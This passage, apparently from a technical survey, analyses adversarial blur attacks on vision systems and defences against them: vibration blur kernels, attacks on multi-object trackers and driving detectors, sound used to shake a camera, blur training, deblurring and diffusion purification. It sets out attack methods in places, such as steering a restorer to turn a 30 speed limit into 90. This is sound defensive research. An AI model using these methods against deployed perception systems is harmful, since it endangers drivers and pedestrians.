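where a is the largest displacement and ω sets the speed of the vibration. The kernel again follows from the time spent at each displacement. A short stretch of length dx takes the time dx/|v|, and the speed is

|v| = aω · |cos(ωt)| = ω · √(a² − x²).

One full cycle lasts 2π/ω, and the image passes each displacement twice in that time, once in each direction. The share of time per unit of length is therefore

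p(x) = 2 / (ω√(a² − x²)) ÷ (2π/ω) = 1 / (π√(a² − x²)).

The unknown ω drops out, so a faster vibration leaves the same blur as long as the exposure covers many cycles. The density is lowest in the middle, where the image moves fastest. It grows without limit towards −a and a, where the image stops and turns around, though the total is still 1. The image spends 29% of the exposure in the outermost tenth of the range, counting both ends together, compared with 10% if it moved at a constant speed.

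To compute the effect on the eight-pixel edge used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), we add up the density over each of five pixels to get the weights in the second row.

| Motion during the exposure | Weights | Blurred row |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1, 1 |
| Vibration | 0.295, 0.141, 0.128, 0.141, 0.295 | 0, 0, 0.30, 0.44, 0.56, 0.70, 1, 1 |

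Vibration blurs an edge into two jumps of 0.30 with a gentler slope between them, rather than an even ramp, so the edge starts to look like two. A thin bright line becomes two bright lines joined by a faint band. The weight at the ends relative to the centre grows with the length of the smear. At 15 pixels, each end gets about 17% of the weight and the central pixel gets 4%.

This gives some support for allowing ABBA to put most of the weight at two distant positions. A vibrating image has a similar but much milder effect. A perturbation set with only uniform kernels excludes this blur.

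If the vibration period is long compared with the exposure time, the blur kernel depends on when in the cycle the frame is exposed. An exposure in mid-swing produces a nearly even smear, while one at a turning point is almost sharp. The blur therefore varies from frame to frame even though the vibration is constant.

### Simulated vibration against trackers and driving models

Bouzidi and colleagues used this model of vibration to attack five recent trackers that follow many people at once. These trackers keep an internal description of each person from frame to frame. The attack searches for the vibration that makes a person's description differ most from the one in the previous frame, so that the tracker fails to link the two. The table reports HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. MOT20 shows much denser crowds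 than MOT17.

| Tracker | MOT17, no attack | MOT17, simulated vibration | MOT20, no attack | MOT20, simulated vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 36.2 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 62.3 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 52.3 | 64.3 | 57.7 |

The losses range from 5 to 19 points, and blur can harm identity tracking more than detection. On MOT20, the identity component of MOTR's score fell from 75.9 to 39.7, while the detection component fell from 40.6 to 34.1. In one example, MOTR had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the blur. A blurred frame can therefore do more harm to a tracker than to a classifier, which processes each image separately.

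A second version of the attack is meant to fill the tracker's limited memory with people who aren't there. It hurt Samba more than the first version did on MOT20, where the score fell to 48.9.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the search. On a sample of MOT17, MOTR's score fell from 52.0 before the search to 49.5 after 5 steps, 43.0 after 50 and 39.9 after 100. But the 52.0 appears to be the score on sharp frames, since an attack with coloured stripes has the same starting score. The amplitudes also start at their smallest allowed values, so a longer search can increase the blur more, and the decline may only mean that heavier blur does more harm. A test of vibration at full amplitude in a random direction would have shown whether the search does more harm than heavy blur alone.

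The simulation has a further weakness. Bouzidi and colleagues replace the vibration with ten copies of the frame, spaced evenly in time over one cycle. Without an offset in the starting point of the cycle, the displacements are

0, ±0.59a and ±0.95a,

each of which occurs twice. That makes five distinct copies with equal weights. They allow displacements of up to about 50 pixels in a full-HD frame, at which the copies would lie 18 to 29 pixels apart. A real vibration would fill those gaps with a continuous smear.

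The search can also tune the starting point of the cycle, which changes where the copies fall. In an exposure that covers hundreds of cycles, the starting point makes no difference, so the attack may exploit a setting that exists only in the simulation. Rerunning the attacked frames with several hundred copies would show how much of the damage remains. Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge they did not validate the attack on real hardware.

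Simulated blur modelled on Poltergeist also harms driving systems, even when no search is used to choose the blur. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* reports tests on two object detectors and three models that estimate distance, all with the radar data left intact. A vertical smear of 20 pixels lowered the detection score from 0.363 to 0.290 for one detector, RADIANT, and from 0.473 to 0.407 for the other, CRN.

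At 80 pixels the scores were 0.272 and 0.354, about three quarters of their original values, and every other type of motion blur in the study lowered them to nearly the same levels. The 20-pixel smear already caused more than half of this loss for CRN and about four fifths of it for RADIANT. The scores probably fell no further because the tests blurred only the front camera, while the cars in the dataset carry six. Heavy blur would have removed the front camera's contribution but left the other five cameras unaffected. If so, the overall loss of 25% understates how badly the detectors fail on the blurred view.

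The models that estimate distance did worse, and the direction of the blur mattered. For one of them, DORN, a vertical smear of 80 pixels made the average error 4.3 times as large, while a horizontal smear of the same length made it 2.2 times as large. An attacker would gain a lot just from choosing between these two directions. Even when nobody is optimizing the blur, test results for one direction cannot be assumed to hold for others.

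### A real camera shaken by sound

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues ran a physical test and found much weaker effects than those in the simulations. They used sound to shake a webcam while it filmed photographs on a screen, then ran YOLO11, a widely used object detector, on the video. The camera had no stabilizer, so the sound had to move its parts directly. They suspect that it moved the autofocus lens, which is light and loosely held.

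At the most harmful settings, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the detector's average confidence by more than 7%. At most other settings, confidence stayed fairly stable. The detector missed bowls and a cup, and it mistook part of a road and a traffic light for people. The frames showed jitter and skewed shapes as well as blur. Skew is common when the image moves while a sensor reads a frame row by row, and no blur kernel can reproduce it.

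The detection rate in this study is the share of the detector's detections that have a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that the detector misses entirely is not counted, so the rate can leave out the most serious kind of failure. Counting how many objects in the photographs the detector still found would have been more informative.

The effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory. The camera touched the source of the sound, so the experiment does not show what would happen at a distance. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues tested a single model of camera and chose the worst settings after trying many. But a camera with a stabilizer may be more vulnerable, because the sound can make the stabilizer's own motor move the image. The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the high success rate of Poltergeist.

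They also state that adversarial training is ineffective against such attacks, arguing that the sound distorts the capture of the image rather than the digital input. They did not test this, and the argument is weak because a detector receives pixel values in either case. Training could help if its blur resembled what a shaken camera records. For vibration, that would mean using blur kernels weighted toward their ends as well as uniform ones.

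## Training on worst-case blur and what it costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial blur training runs the attack during training, so the model learns from the blurs it currently handles worst. Random blur augmentation picks blurs at random instead of searching for the worst ones, and needs far less computing time. Few researchers seem to have compared the two directly. In the most complete comparison, which mixed blur with other corruptions, the search improved worst-case accuracy but barely changed accuracy on ordinary corrupted images.

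### The training loop

One step of the loop has three parts:

1. Take a batch of sharp training pictures and set aside a share s of them to stay sharp.
2. For each of the others, search the perturbation set for the blur with the highest loss under the model's current weights.
3. Apply those blurs, compute the loss on the whole batch and adjust the weights to lower it.

The training therefore lowers

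s · L(sharp pictures) + (1 − s) · L(worst blurs found),

where each L is an average loss. With s = 0, this is the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues popularized. Random blur augmentation replaces the search in the second part with a random draw.

The search for the worst-case blur has to run again at every training step, because the worst blur changes with the model's weights. A model that has just learned to classify images with horizontal motion blur may now be weakest on vertical blur. Images blurred once to fool an already trained network therefore become outdated as training proceeds.

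An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust the weights and takes about twice as long. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, an ordinary step takes 3, and a grid search adds 1 for every kernel it tries. In the bird experiment by Clarysse and colleagues, the training search tried seven kernel sizes, which makes 10 units per step, or a little over three times as long as ordinary training. A grid of 84 lengths and angles would take 29 times as long as ordinary training, and a gradient search with ten steps would take 11 times as long. Blurring images without a search adds almost no time. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) needed 3,768 seconds to train a network with blur and 3,729 seconds without.

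### How many pictures should stay sharp

Raj and Gandhi trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. They used Gaussian blur and did not search for the worst case, but adversarial training also requires choosing a mixture. Their preferred schedule blurs every picture heavily for the first 13 of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and reduces the blur over the next 27. The last 160 epochs use mostly sharp pictures, with 20% still blurred so that the network does not forget what it learned earlier.

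| Training | Error on sharp pictures | Average error on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| 20% of pictures blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Heavy blur first, then 20% blurred | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| Heavy blur first, then only sharp pictures | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Sharp pictures first, then heavier and heavier blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| All pictures heavily blurred throughout | 67.67% | 68.16% |

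Blurring a fifth of the training pictures raised the error on sharp pictures by 0.75 percentage points, while blurring all of them raised it to two thirds. The blur schedule mattered much less, as long as training still included both sharp and blurred pictures at the end. Starting with heavy blur, instead of using a constant 20%, lowered the corruption error and raised the error on sharp pictures, each by less than half a point. Raj and Gandhi credit the schedule for the lower corruption error, but the same method averaged 18.78% over three runs in another of their experiments, so the difference may be chance.

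The fourth row is puzzling because that network trained only on sharp pictures for its last 180 epochs and still got a fifth of them wrong. Raj and Gandhi blame forgetting, but forgetting how to handle blur should not hurt a network on sharp pictures. Early blur may have done lasting damage, as other researchers had reported earlier, or the run may have gone badly.

The training reduced accuracy on sharp pictures more when the pictures were larger. On 100 ImageNet classes, the preferred schedule raised a ResNet-50's error on sharp pictures from 10.96% to 15.98%, while its average error on corruptions fell only from 51.86% to 49.03%. A network used mostly on sharp pictures would do worse after this training. Starting with heavier blur also increased the error on sharp pictures. With a ResNet-18, it was 14.18% when the Gaussian's standard deviation started at 4 pixels, 15.24% at 8 and 17.48%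 at 16.

Training on blur can leave clean accuracy intact when the blur is milder and more of the training pictures are sharp. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-152 on five datasets, giving sharp and randomly blurred pictures equal weight in the loss. They set the blur just strong enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Clean accuracy held up on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, where it rose, but fell somewhat on the fifth, which has 230 classes. Training on adversarial noise lowered clean accuracy on four of the five. This doesn't show that training on blur harms clean accuracy less than training on noise, because the noise was found by a search while the blur was random.

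### Three models and three tests

A fair experiment trains the same network three ways: on sharp pictures only, with random blur augmentation, and with adversarial blur training. It then tests each version on sharp pictures, random blur and the worst blur a search can find. Comparing the first two models shows how much training on any blur helps, and comparing the last two shows how much the search adds.

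For a fair comparison, the random-blur and adversarial-blur models should be trained on the same share of sharp pictures and equally severe blur. The random-blur model should therefore reuse the blur lengths found by the adversarial search and draw only the angles at random. It should also get a second training run with as much computing time as the adversarial model. The search used for testing should be stronger than the one used in training, because otherwise a high score may mean only that the model has learned to resist the training search.

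Guo and colleagues' supplement reports a single training experiment with ABBA. They trained one Inception-ResNet-v2 on 1.1 million sharp ImageNet pictures and another on 1.3 million pictures, 0.2 million of them blurred by ABBA. On ImageNet-C's motion blur, the top-1 error (the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is wrong) was 73.0% for the first model and 53.2% for the second.

That is a large improvement, but they report only two of the nine figures that the full design requires. They give no accuracy on sharp pictures, so any loss there is unknown. They also did not train a model on 0.2 million randomly blurred pictures. Random straight smears might have helped just as much, because they resemble ImageNet-C's motion blur more closely than ABBA's smears do.

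The starting error of 73.0% also looks high. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that an ordinary ResNet-50, usually the weaker network, has an average error of about 61% on these pictures over the five severities. Unless Guo and colleagues tested only the heavier severities, their first model was poorly trained and therefore easy to improve. It may also have been trained on fewer photographs. ImageNet's training collection holds about 1.28 million pictures, so the larger set may be the whole collection with some pictures blurred, and the smaller set may be the same collection without those pictures.

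They also seem to have made the blurred pictures once, before training, rather than searching for new blurs at every training step. This saves a lot of computing time. Ten search steps on 0.2 million pictures take about 6 million units on the scale above, compared with 351 million for 90 epochs of ordinary training on 1.3 million pictures. But the model learns from blurs that fooled an earlier network, and these may no longer be the hardest ones for the model being trained.

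### Learning the perturbation set from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, came much closer to the full design. They trained a neural network to produce the allowed alterations, using pairs that each had one sharp and one corrupted image, rather than defining the alterations with a formula.

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. One part of it, the encoder, looks at both pictures of a pair and summarizes the difference between them in a list of numbers z. The other part, the generator g, rebuilds the corrupted picture from the sharp one and z. After training, the perturbation set is

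T(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

An attack searches for the most harmful z by gradient ascent, while augmentation draws z at random. Wong and Kolter prove that if the autoencoder is trained well enough, the set contains a close approximation of the corruptions in the data, which a worst-case test requires. They also prove that random draws tend to land near those corruptions, which makes them useful for augmentation.

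The researchers trained the generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 corruptions from the blur, weather and digital groups, each at its highest severity. They then trained classifiers in four ways. In the table, the medium set covers half of the encoded corruptions and the large set covers three quarters.

| Training | Sharp | Corrupted | Three corruptions not used in training | Worst case, medium set | Worst case, large set |
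|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst case found in the generator's set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the search. On sharp pictures and ordinary corruptions, the two models differ by no more than 0.3 points. On the worst cases, the search adds 2.8 points in the medium set and 12.2 in the large one. Most of the gain comes from training on randomly drawn corruptions, which alone raises accuracy on the medium set by 45.5 points. Clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points with the search and 0.7 without it. Training directly on the corrupted pictures lowers it by 4.6 points, perhaps because those pictures are all severely corrupted, while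 the generator also makes mild versions.

In their text, Wong and Kolter compare the 66% in the last row with 17.8% for training directly on the corrupted pictures. The 17.8% is for the large set, and the corresponding figure for the medium set is 37.2%.

The experiment covers fog and compression as well as blur, so it doesn't show what the search would add for blur alone. Both columns of worst-case scores also favour the two models trained on the generator's output, because the attack can use only pictures from the same generator. The scores don't measure performance on real corruptions that the generator cannot reproduce.

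A second experiment trained a network to label the materials in real photographs of a thousand scenes under 25 kinds of lighting. Training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under ordinary lighting changes and 27.1% in the worst case found. Adversarial training through the generator gave 41.7% and 35.4%. Training on random draws from the generator gave 41.5% under ordinary lighting, so the lower score comes from the generator rather than the adversarial search. If the same holds for blur, people with many pairs of sharp and truly blurred photographs may do better to train on them directly, unless their goal is worst-case accuracy.

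### When training on the worst blur backfires

Clarysse and colleagues found that training on the worst blur can make a model less robust to that same blur. They trained a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell water birds from land birds, a task it does almost perfectly when trained on plenty of sharp pictures. The researchers made the pictures by pasting birds cut from photographs onto random backgrounds, then blurred only the bird, with a horizontal smear of up to 15 pixels. For adversarial training, they replaced every picture with its worst blurred version. The search for the worst blur at test time was exhaustive, so a weak attack cannot explain the result.

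As the blur allowed in training got heavier, robust error rose slightly with 20 training pictures but fell with the larger training set. The text gives the size of the larger set as 50, but a caption also mentions 30. The results are averages over five runs, shown as curves without exact values.

To explain the rise, Clarysse and colleagues split robust error into two parts. Standard error is the share of sharp pictures that the model gets wrong. Susceptibility is the share of pictures for which some allowed blur changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. A picture adds to robust error only if the model gets it wrong when sharp or changes its answer under some blur, so

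robust error ≤ standard error + susceptibility.

The two sides differ only by the pictures that meet both conditions, which the right side counts twice. Training on the worst blur is meant to reduce susceptibility. With 20 pictures it did, but standard error rose by more than susceptibility fell.

### Why a few examples can mislead the classifier

Clarysse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a simple linear model. Each example is a list of d numbers. The first is the signal, which is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining d − 1 numbers are random noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the class. An attack on the signal can move the first number towards the other class by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so the class never changes. Motion blur on the bird is roughly similar, because it weakens the part of the picture that identifies the class.

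Suppose there are n training examples, fewer than the d − 1 noise numbers. Some combination of the noise numbers will then separate the two classes in the training set perfectly, just by luck. The margin γ of this lucky separation is roughly σ√((d − 1)/n), so it is wider when there are fewer examples. Training looks for the classifier with the widest overall margin, and that classifier weights signal and noise in the ratio

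(r − 2ε_train) : 2γ.

Training on the worst case pushes every example towards the boundary along the signal. The signal now separates the classes by r − 2ε_train instead of r, while the noise separates them as well as before. The classifier therefore leans more on the noise, which is useless for new examples. Its robust error is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train) · (r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. This error grows with ε_train whatever the strength of the test attack, so in this model the best defence is not to train on the attack at all.

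One of their simulations used r = 6, d = 1,000, n = 50, σ = 1 and ε_test = 2.5. The margin γ is then about 4.5, and training on the full attack changes the ratio of signal to noise from 6 : 8.9 to 1 : 8.9. The formulas give these errors:

| Training | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| On the worst case, ε_train = 2.5 | 36.9% | 20.8% | 47.8% |

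Susceptibility falls because the classifier's output depends less on the number that the attack changes. If the output didn't depend on the signal at all, susceptibility would be zero, but accuracy would be no better than chance.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, with fewer examples than noise dimensions and a signal in one fixed direction. Worst-case training never helps under these conditions, so the theorem cannot predict how many pictures a real network needs before it starts to help. That number depends on the attack. When Clarysse and colleagues brightened or darkened the bird instead of blurring it, worst-case training hurt with fewer than 200 pictures and helped with more. Even when training was stopped early, robust error under the lighting attack with 20 pictures was 33.5% after worst-case training, compared with 29.1% after ordinary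 training.

The experiment had no random-blur control, so it is also unclear how much of the harm comes from searching for the worst-case blur. In the linear model, random shifts would probably do similar damage. If training draws a new shift for each example at every epoch, some draws will come close to the worst case, and the widest-margin classifier depends on the examples nearest the boundary. Keeping some sharp examples would not help the linear model either, because the shifted copies lie nearer the boundary. It might help a neural network, since a few sharp pictures seem to matter a lot in Raj and Gandhi's experiments.

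The practical risk is small for most users, because few people train a classifier on 20 pictures. It could matter for rare diseases or species, where a tester should compare robust error with and without blur training before assuming that the training helped.

### Blur training of vision transformers

The experiments so far used convolutional networks. Many current systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across all of them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that training on blur makes transformers better on blurred pictures, but none of those described here searched for the worst-case blur.

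In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the widely used transformer ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred ImageNet pictures. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they gave every picture in a training set the same Gaussian blur. Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 72.5% when the training blur had a standard deviation of 1 pixel, to 74.4% at 2 pixels and 75.3% at 4.

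Accuracy on sharp pictures changed little or not at all, although the fine-tuning used only blurred ones. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on blurred pictures had done badly on sharp ones, but it was trained from scratch. ViT-B/16 had already been trained on millions of sharp pictures, and ten epochs or fewer of gentle fine-tuning apparently did not erase what it had learned. Gao and colleagues give no exact clean accuracy, and with 1,000 test pictures a loss of a point or so would be hard to distinguish from chance.

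In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) used two copies of a pretrained transformer. They kept one copy, the teacher, fixed and gave it sharp pictures. They trained the other, the student, to produce the same internal description from a blurred version of each picture. They then trained the student to classify blurred pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. With a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels, the student reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a transformer trained on the blurred pictures in the usual way. At 9 pixels, the accuracies were 83.9% and 80.1%.

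The teacher helps more when the blur is heavy, but the loss of accuracy on sharp pictures is unknown because each model was tested only on the kind of distortion it was trained on. The loss could be substantial, since the student gets no sharp pictures after pretraining. The method also needs a separate model for each kind of distortion, so a camera system would have to identify the type of blur to choose the right model.

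Training on blur can also help large models that answer questions about pictures. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) presents a tool that generates training pictures of digital measuring instruments, and uses it to fine-tune InternVL2.5-26B to read the displays. The reading score was 32.92 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 88.89 after training on 10,000 pictures without motion blur, and 95.16 when about 20% of the 10,000 had motion blur of varying strength and direction. There is no separate score for sharp pictures, so a small loss on them could be hidden in the total.

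### Blur training and noise

Training on blur does not reliably protect a model from noise. Gao and colleagues found that transformers trained on blur did about as well as the original model on noisy pictures, and that transformers trained on noise did about as well as the original on blurred pictures. In the five-dataset study by Gulshad and colleagues, training on Gaussian blur sometimes made a network worse on Gaussian noise.

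Raj and Gandhi found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where their schedule also reduced errors on several kinds of noise. The difference may come from whether the network was pretrained. Blur removes fine detail, so a network trained from scratch on heavily blurred pictures has to rely on larger shapes, which noise disturbs less. A pretrained network already relies on fine detail. Blurred pictures contain hardly any, so fine-tuning on them does little to reduce that reliance, and noise can still cause errors.

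The evidence that training on blur also protects against adversarial noise is weak. Gulshad and colleagues report that training on blur, like training on their other natural alterations, recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network was more accurate on attacked pictures than the ordinary network was on sharp ones. An attack aimed at the retrained network should not produce that result, so they probably made the noise against the original network and reused it. Raj and Gandhi report a smaller gain, with the success rate of a weak noise attack (2 of 255 brightness steps) falling from 54.3% to 50.4%. A model trained on blur therefore still needs a separate test against adversarial noise.

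## Removing the blur before classification

An engineer can put a deblurring program in front of a classifier instead of retraining the classifier on blurred pictures. This is useful when the classifier belongs to someone else or costs too much to retrain. But sharp pictures also go through the program, which may damage them, and an attacker who knows about the program can search for blurs it fails to remove.

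### Why blur is hard to undo

Blur weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. If a picture contains smooth stripes that repeat every T pixels, a uniform kernel n pixels long multiplies their contrast by

sin(πn/T) / (n · sin(π/T)).

A five-pixel kernel leaves stripes that repeat every 20 pixels with 90% of their contrast and stripes that repeat every 6 pixels with 20%. It completely removes stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and no calculation can recover them, because a plain grey patch would produce the same blurred image. A restorer can recover the 6-pixel stripes by multiplying their contrast by five, but this also multiplies any sensor noise with the same spacing by five.

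In blind deblurring, the usual case, the restorer has to estimate the blur kernel as well as the sharp picture. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) point out in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* that many combinations of sharp picture and blur produce the same blurred picture. For example, a row of pixel values 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 could be a hard edge smeared over five pixels or a soft shadow in focus.

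Deblurring networks learn to make this guess from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures, so they depend on the blurring method. The usual method is to average video frames, which gives the network no examples of the uneven weights that ABBA uses. The network may also do worse on real photographs, so *Geodesic Flow Matching on a Riemannian Degradation Manifold for Blind Image Restoration* (2026) reports separate results on real blur for a restorer trained on GoPro, a standard dataset of synthetic motion blur.

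### DeblurGANv2 against ABBA

Guo and colleagues passed their attacked pictures through DeblurGANv2, a blind deblurring network, before classifying them. They compared ABBA with its uniform-kernel version, which optimizes only the paths. In the original paper they argued that ABBA resists deblurring better than normal motion blur. The NeurIPS reviewer who saw a clear difference between the two kinds of blur asked for a fair test with a deblurring network trained on adversarial blur. The supplement therefore adds a version of DeblurGANv2 retrained on ABBA's pictures. The table gives attack success rates for pictures made to fool Inception-v3.

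| Attack and classifier | No deblurring | DeblurGANv2 | DeblurGANv2 retrained on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| ABBA, Inception-v4 | 31.1% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| ABBA, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Uniform kernel, Inception-v3 | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |
| Uniform kernel, Inception-v4 | 20.8% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Uniform kernel, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

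On Inception-v3, the original DeblurGANv2 cut ABBA's success rate by 52% and the uniform kernel's by 58%, so ABBA was only slightly harder to remove. The gap was wider on the other two classifiers, where deblurring cut ABBA's success rate by 22% and 39%, compared with 52% and 75% for the uniform kernel.

Retraining the restorer on images blurred by ABBA made it worse on uniform blur. The uniform kernel's success rate rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on all three classifiers, while ABBA's fell by 8.5 points on Inception-v3 and by less than 2 on the others. The reviewer was apparently right that the two kinds of blur differ, at least for this network. Training on a mixture of both might avoid most of the decline, but Guo and colleagues don't report testing this.

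Retraining the restorer helps against an attacker but not against ordinary movement at constant speed, for which the original is better. An attacker who can use either ABBA or the uniform kernel would choose ABBA against the original restorer and succeed on 31.4% of pictures on Inception-v3. Against the retrained one, the attacker would switch to the uniform kernel and succeed on 26.4%, so retraining lowers the attacker's best success rate by 5 points.

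These tests don't include sharp pictures, so the cost in clean accuracy is unknown. The attacks also targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the restorer R would instead look for the blur that solves

max over x′ in T(x) of L(θ, R(x′), y).

DeblurGANv2 is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through both it and the classifier to adjust the blur settings. The blurs in the table would still be available to the attacker, so the table's success rates are lower limits on what a good search would achieve.

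### Training a defocus restorer on AdvBokeh

The same idea did almost nothing for defocus blur. In *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, the paper that describes AdvBokeh, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned IFAN, a defocus-deblurring network, on its original training pictures plus AdvBokeh versions of them. Its PSNR on test photographs rose from 25.366 to 25.381 decibels, which means mean squared error fell by about 0.3%. LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, worsened slightly, from 0.2174 to 0.2184.

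Huang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but a change this small could come from the extra training alone. Fine-tuning IFAN for equally long on the original pictures would have shown whether it did. They also did not test whether the restored pictures were easier to classify.

### Attacks on the restorer itself

A deblurring network can be easier to fool than the classifier behind it. Gandikota and colleagues searched for the faint noise that, when added to blurred pictures, most damaged the restored result. With changes of at most 4/255, DeblurGANv2's PSNR on faces fell from 27.13 to 5.65 decibels, which is about 140 times the squared error. At the same noise level, they could also steer blind deblurring networks to turn a woman into a baby, an elephant into a tiger, and a speed limit of 30 into 90. A classifier that correctly classified the restored sign would then report the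 wrong limit.

Restorers that receive the true kernel were harder to steer, and one of them lost only about 3 decibels on faces. But someone defending against adversarial blur doesn't know the kernel, so they can't use these restorers. Gandikota and colleagues also found that these restorers became easier to attack as the blur kernel grew from 11 to 25 pixels, so heavy blur makes the restorer less stable as well as hiding detail.

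Adversarial training helps, at a price. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, trained two deblurring networks on GoPro with noise of up to 8/255 added to half of the inputs. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Network | Blurred input, no attack | Blurred input, attacked |
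|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 dB | 7.58 dB |
| Restormer, adversarially trained | 30.25 dB | 21.58 dB |
| NAFNet | 32.87 dB | 5.95 dB |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 29.91 dB | 12.73 dB |

Without an attack, Restormer loses 1.74 decibels, which means about 50% more squared error, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that the restored pictures remain noticeably blurry. Under attack, its score fell from 23.50 decibels after 10 steps to 21.58 after 20, so a longer attack would probably do more damage.

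*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) compares two deblurring networks on CIFAR-10. As the noise grew, the ordinary network began to add artefacts and invented detail, while the robustly trained one still produced coherent pictures. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) describes a face restorer designed to amplify small input changes less. All of these experiments used noise as the disturbance, so they don't measure how well a restorer withstands a blur chosen to make it fail.

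### Estimating the picture and the blur together

Purification is a defence that uses a generative model to turn an attacked picture into a more typical one before classification. Many purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns what pictures usually look like by being trained to remove noise from them. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the attacker's noise, then removes both. This suits attacks that add noise, but denoising doesn't necessarily undo a blur.

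Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, model the blur explicitly. They assume that the received picture x′ is an unknown sharp picture x convolved with an unknown kernel k, and look for the most probable pair. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x, k | x′) = log p(x) + log p(k) + log p(x′ | x, k) + constant.

In practice they minimize a sum of three penalties,

‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁‖k − k₀‖² + λ₂‖x′ − k ∗ x‖²,

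where D is the diffusion model's denoiser, n is random noise of strength σ, and k₀ is the identity kernel. The first penalty is high for an unlikely picture, the second for a kernel far from "no blur", and the third for a pair that doesn't reproduce the received picture. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The procedure is:

1. Start with x equal to the received picture and k equal to the identity.
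2. Add noise to x, denoise it, and measure how far the result is from x.
3. Blur x with k and measure how far the result is from the received picture.
4. Adjust x to reduce both differences.
5. Adjust k to reduce the mismatch with the received picture without moving too far from the identity.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, up to 500 times, and give the final x to the classifier.

At the start, the second and third penalties are zero, so only the diffusion model can push x away from the blurred picture. The method therefore depends on the model treating blur as unusual. This is more plausible for traffic signs, which have crisp edges, than for photographs, where the background is often out of focus.

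Nan and colleagues tested the defence on 512 pictures from each of three collections, GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under their blur attack. LM is a purifier that only moves a picture towards higher probability. The last row is a version of NAPPure that runs without information about which of four kinds of attack was used.

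| Defence | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% / 57.4% | 96.7% / 9.6% | 75.8% / 11.3% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% / 61.7% | 78.3% / 20.1% | not reported |
| DiffPure | 89.3% / 61.5% | 89.3% / 59.4% | 69.9% / 20.8% |
| LM | 93.2% / 53.3% | 85.0% / 60.2% | 68.0% / 12.1% |
| NAPPure | 94.5% / 86.9% | 91.9% / 66.4% | 69.1% / 21.5% |
| NAPPure, attack type unknown | 93.8% / 76.2% | 87.3% / 60.5% | not reported |

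NAPPure works well on traffic signs, where it loses only 0.6 points on sharp pictures. On CIFAR-10 it loses 4.8 points and leads the other purifiers by about 6 points. On ImageNet it loses 6.7 points on sharp pictures and beats DiffPure under attack by only 0.7 points, or about three pictures.

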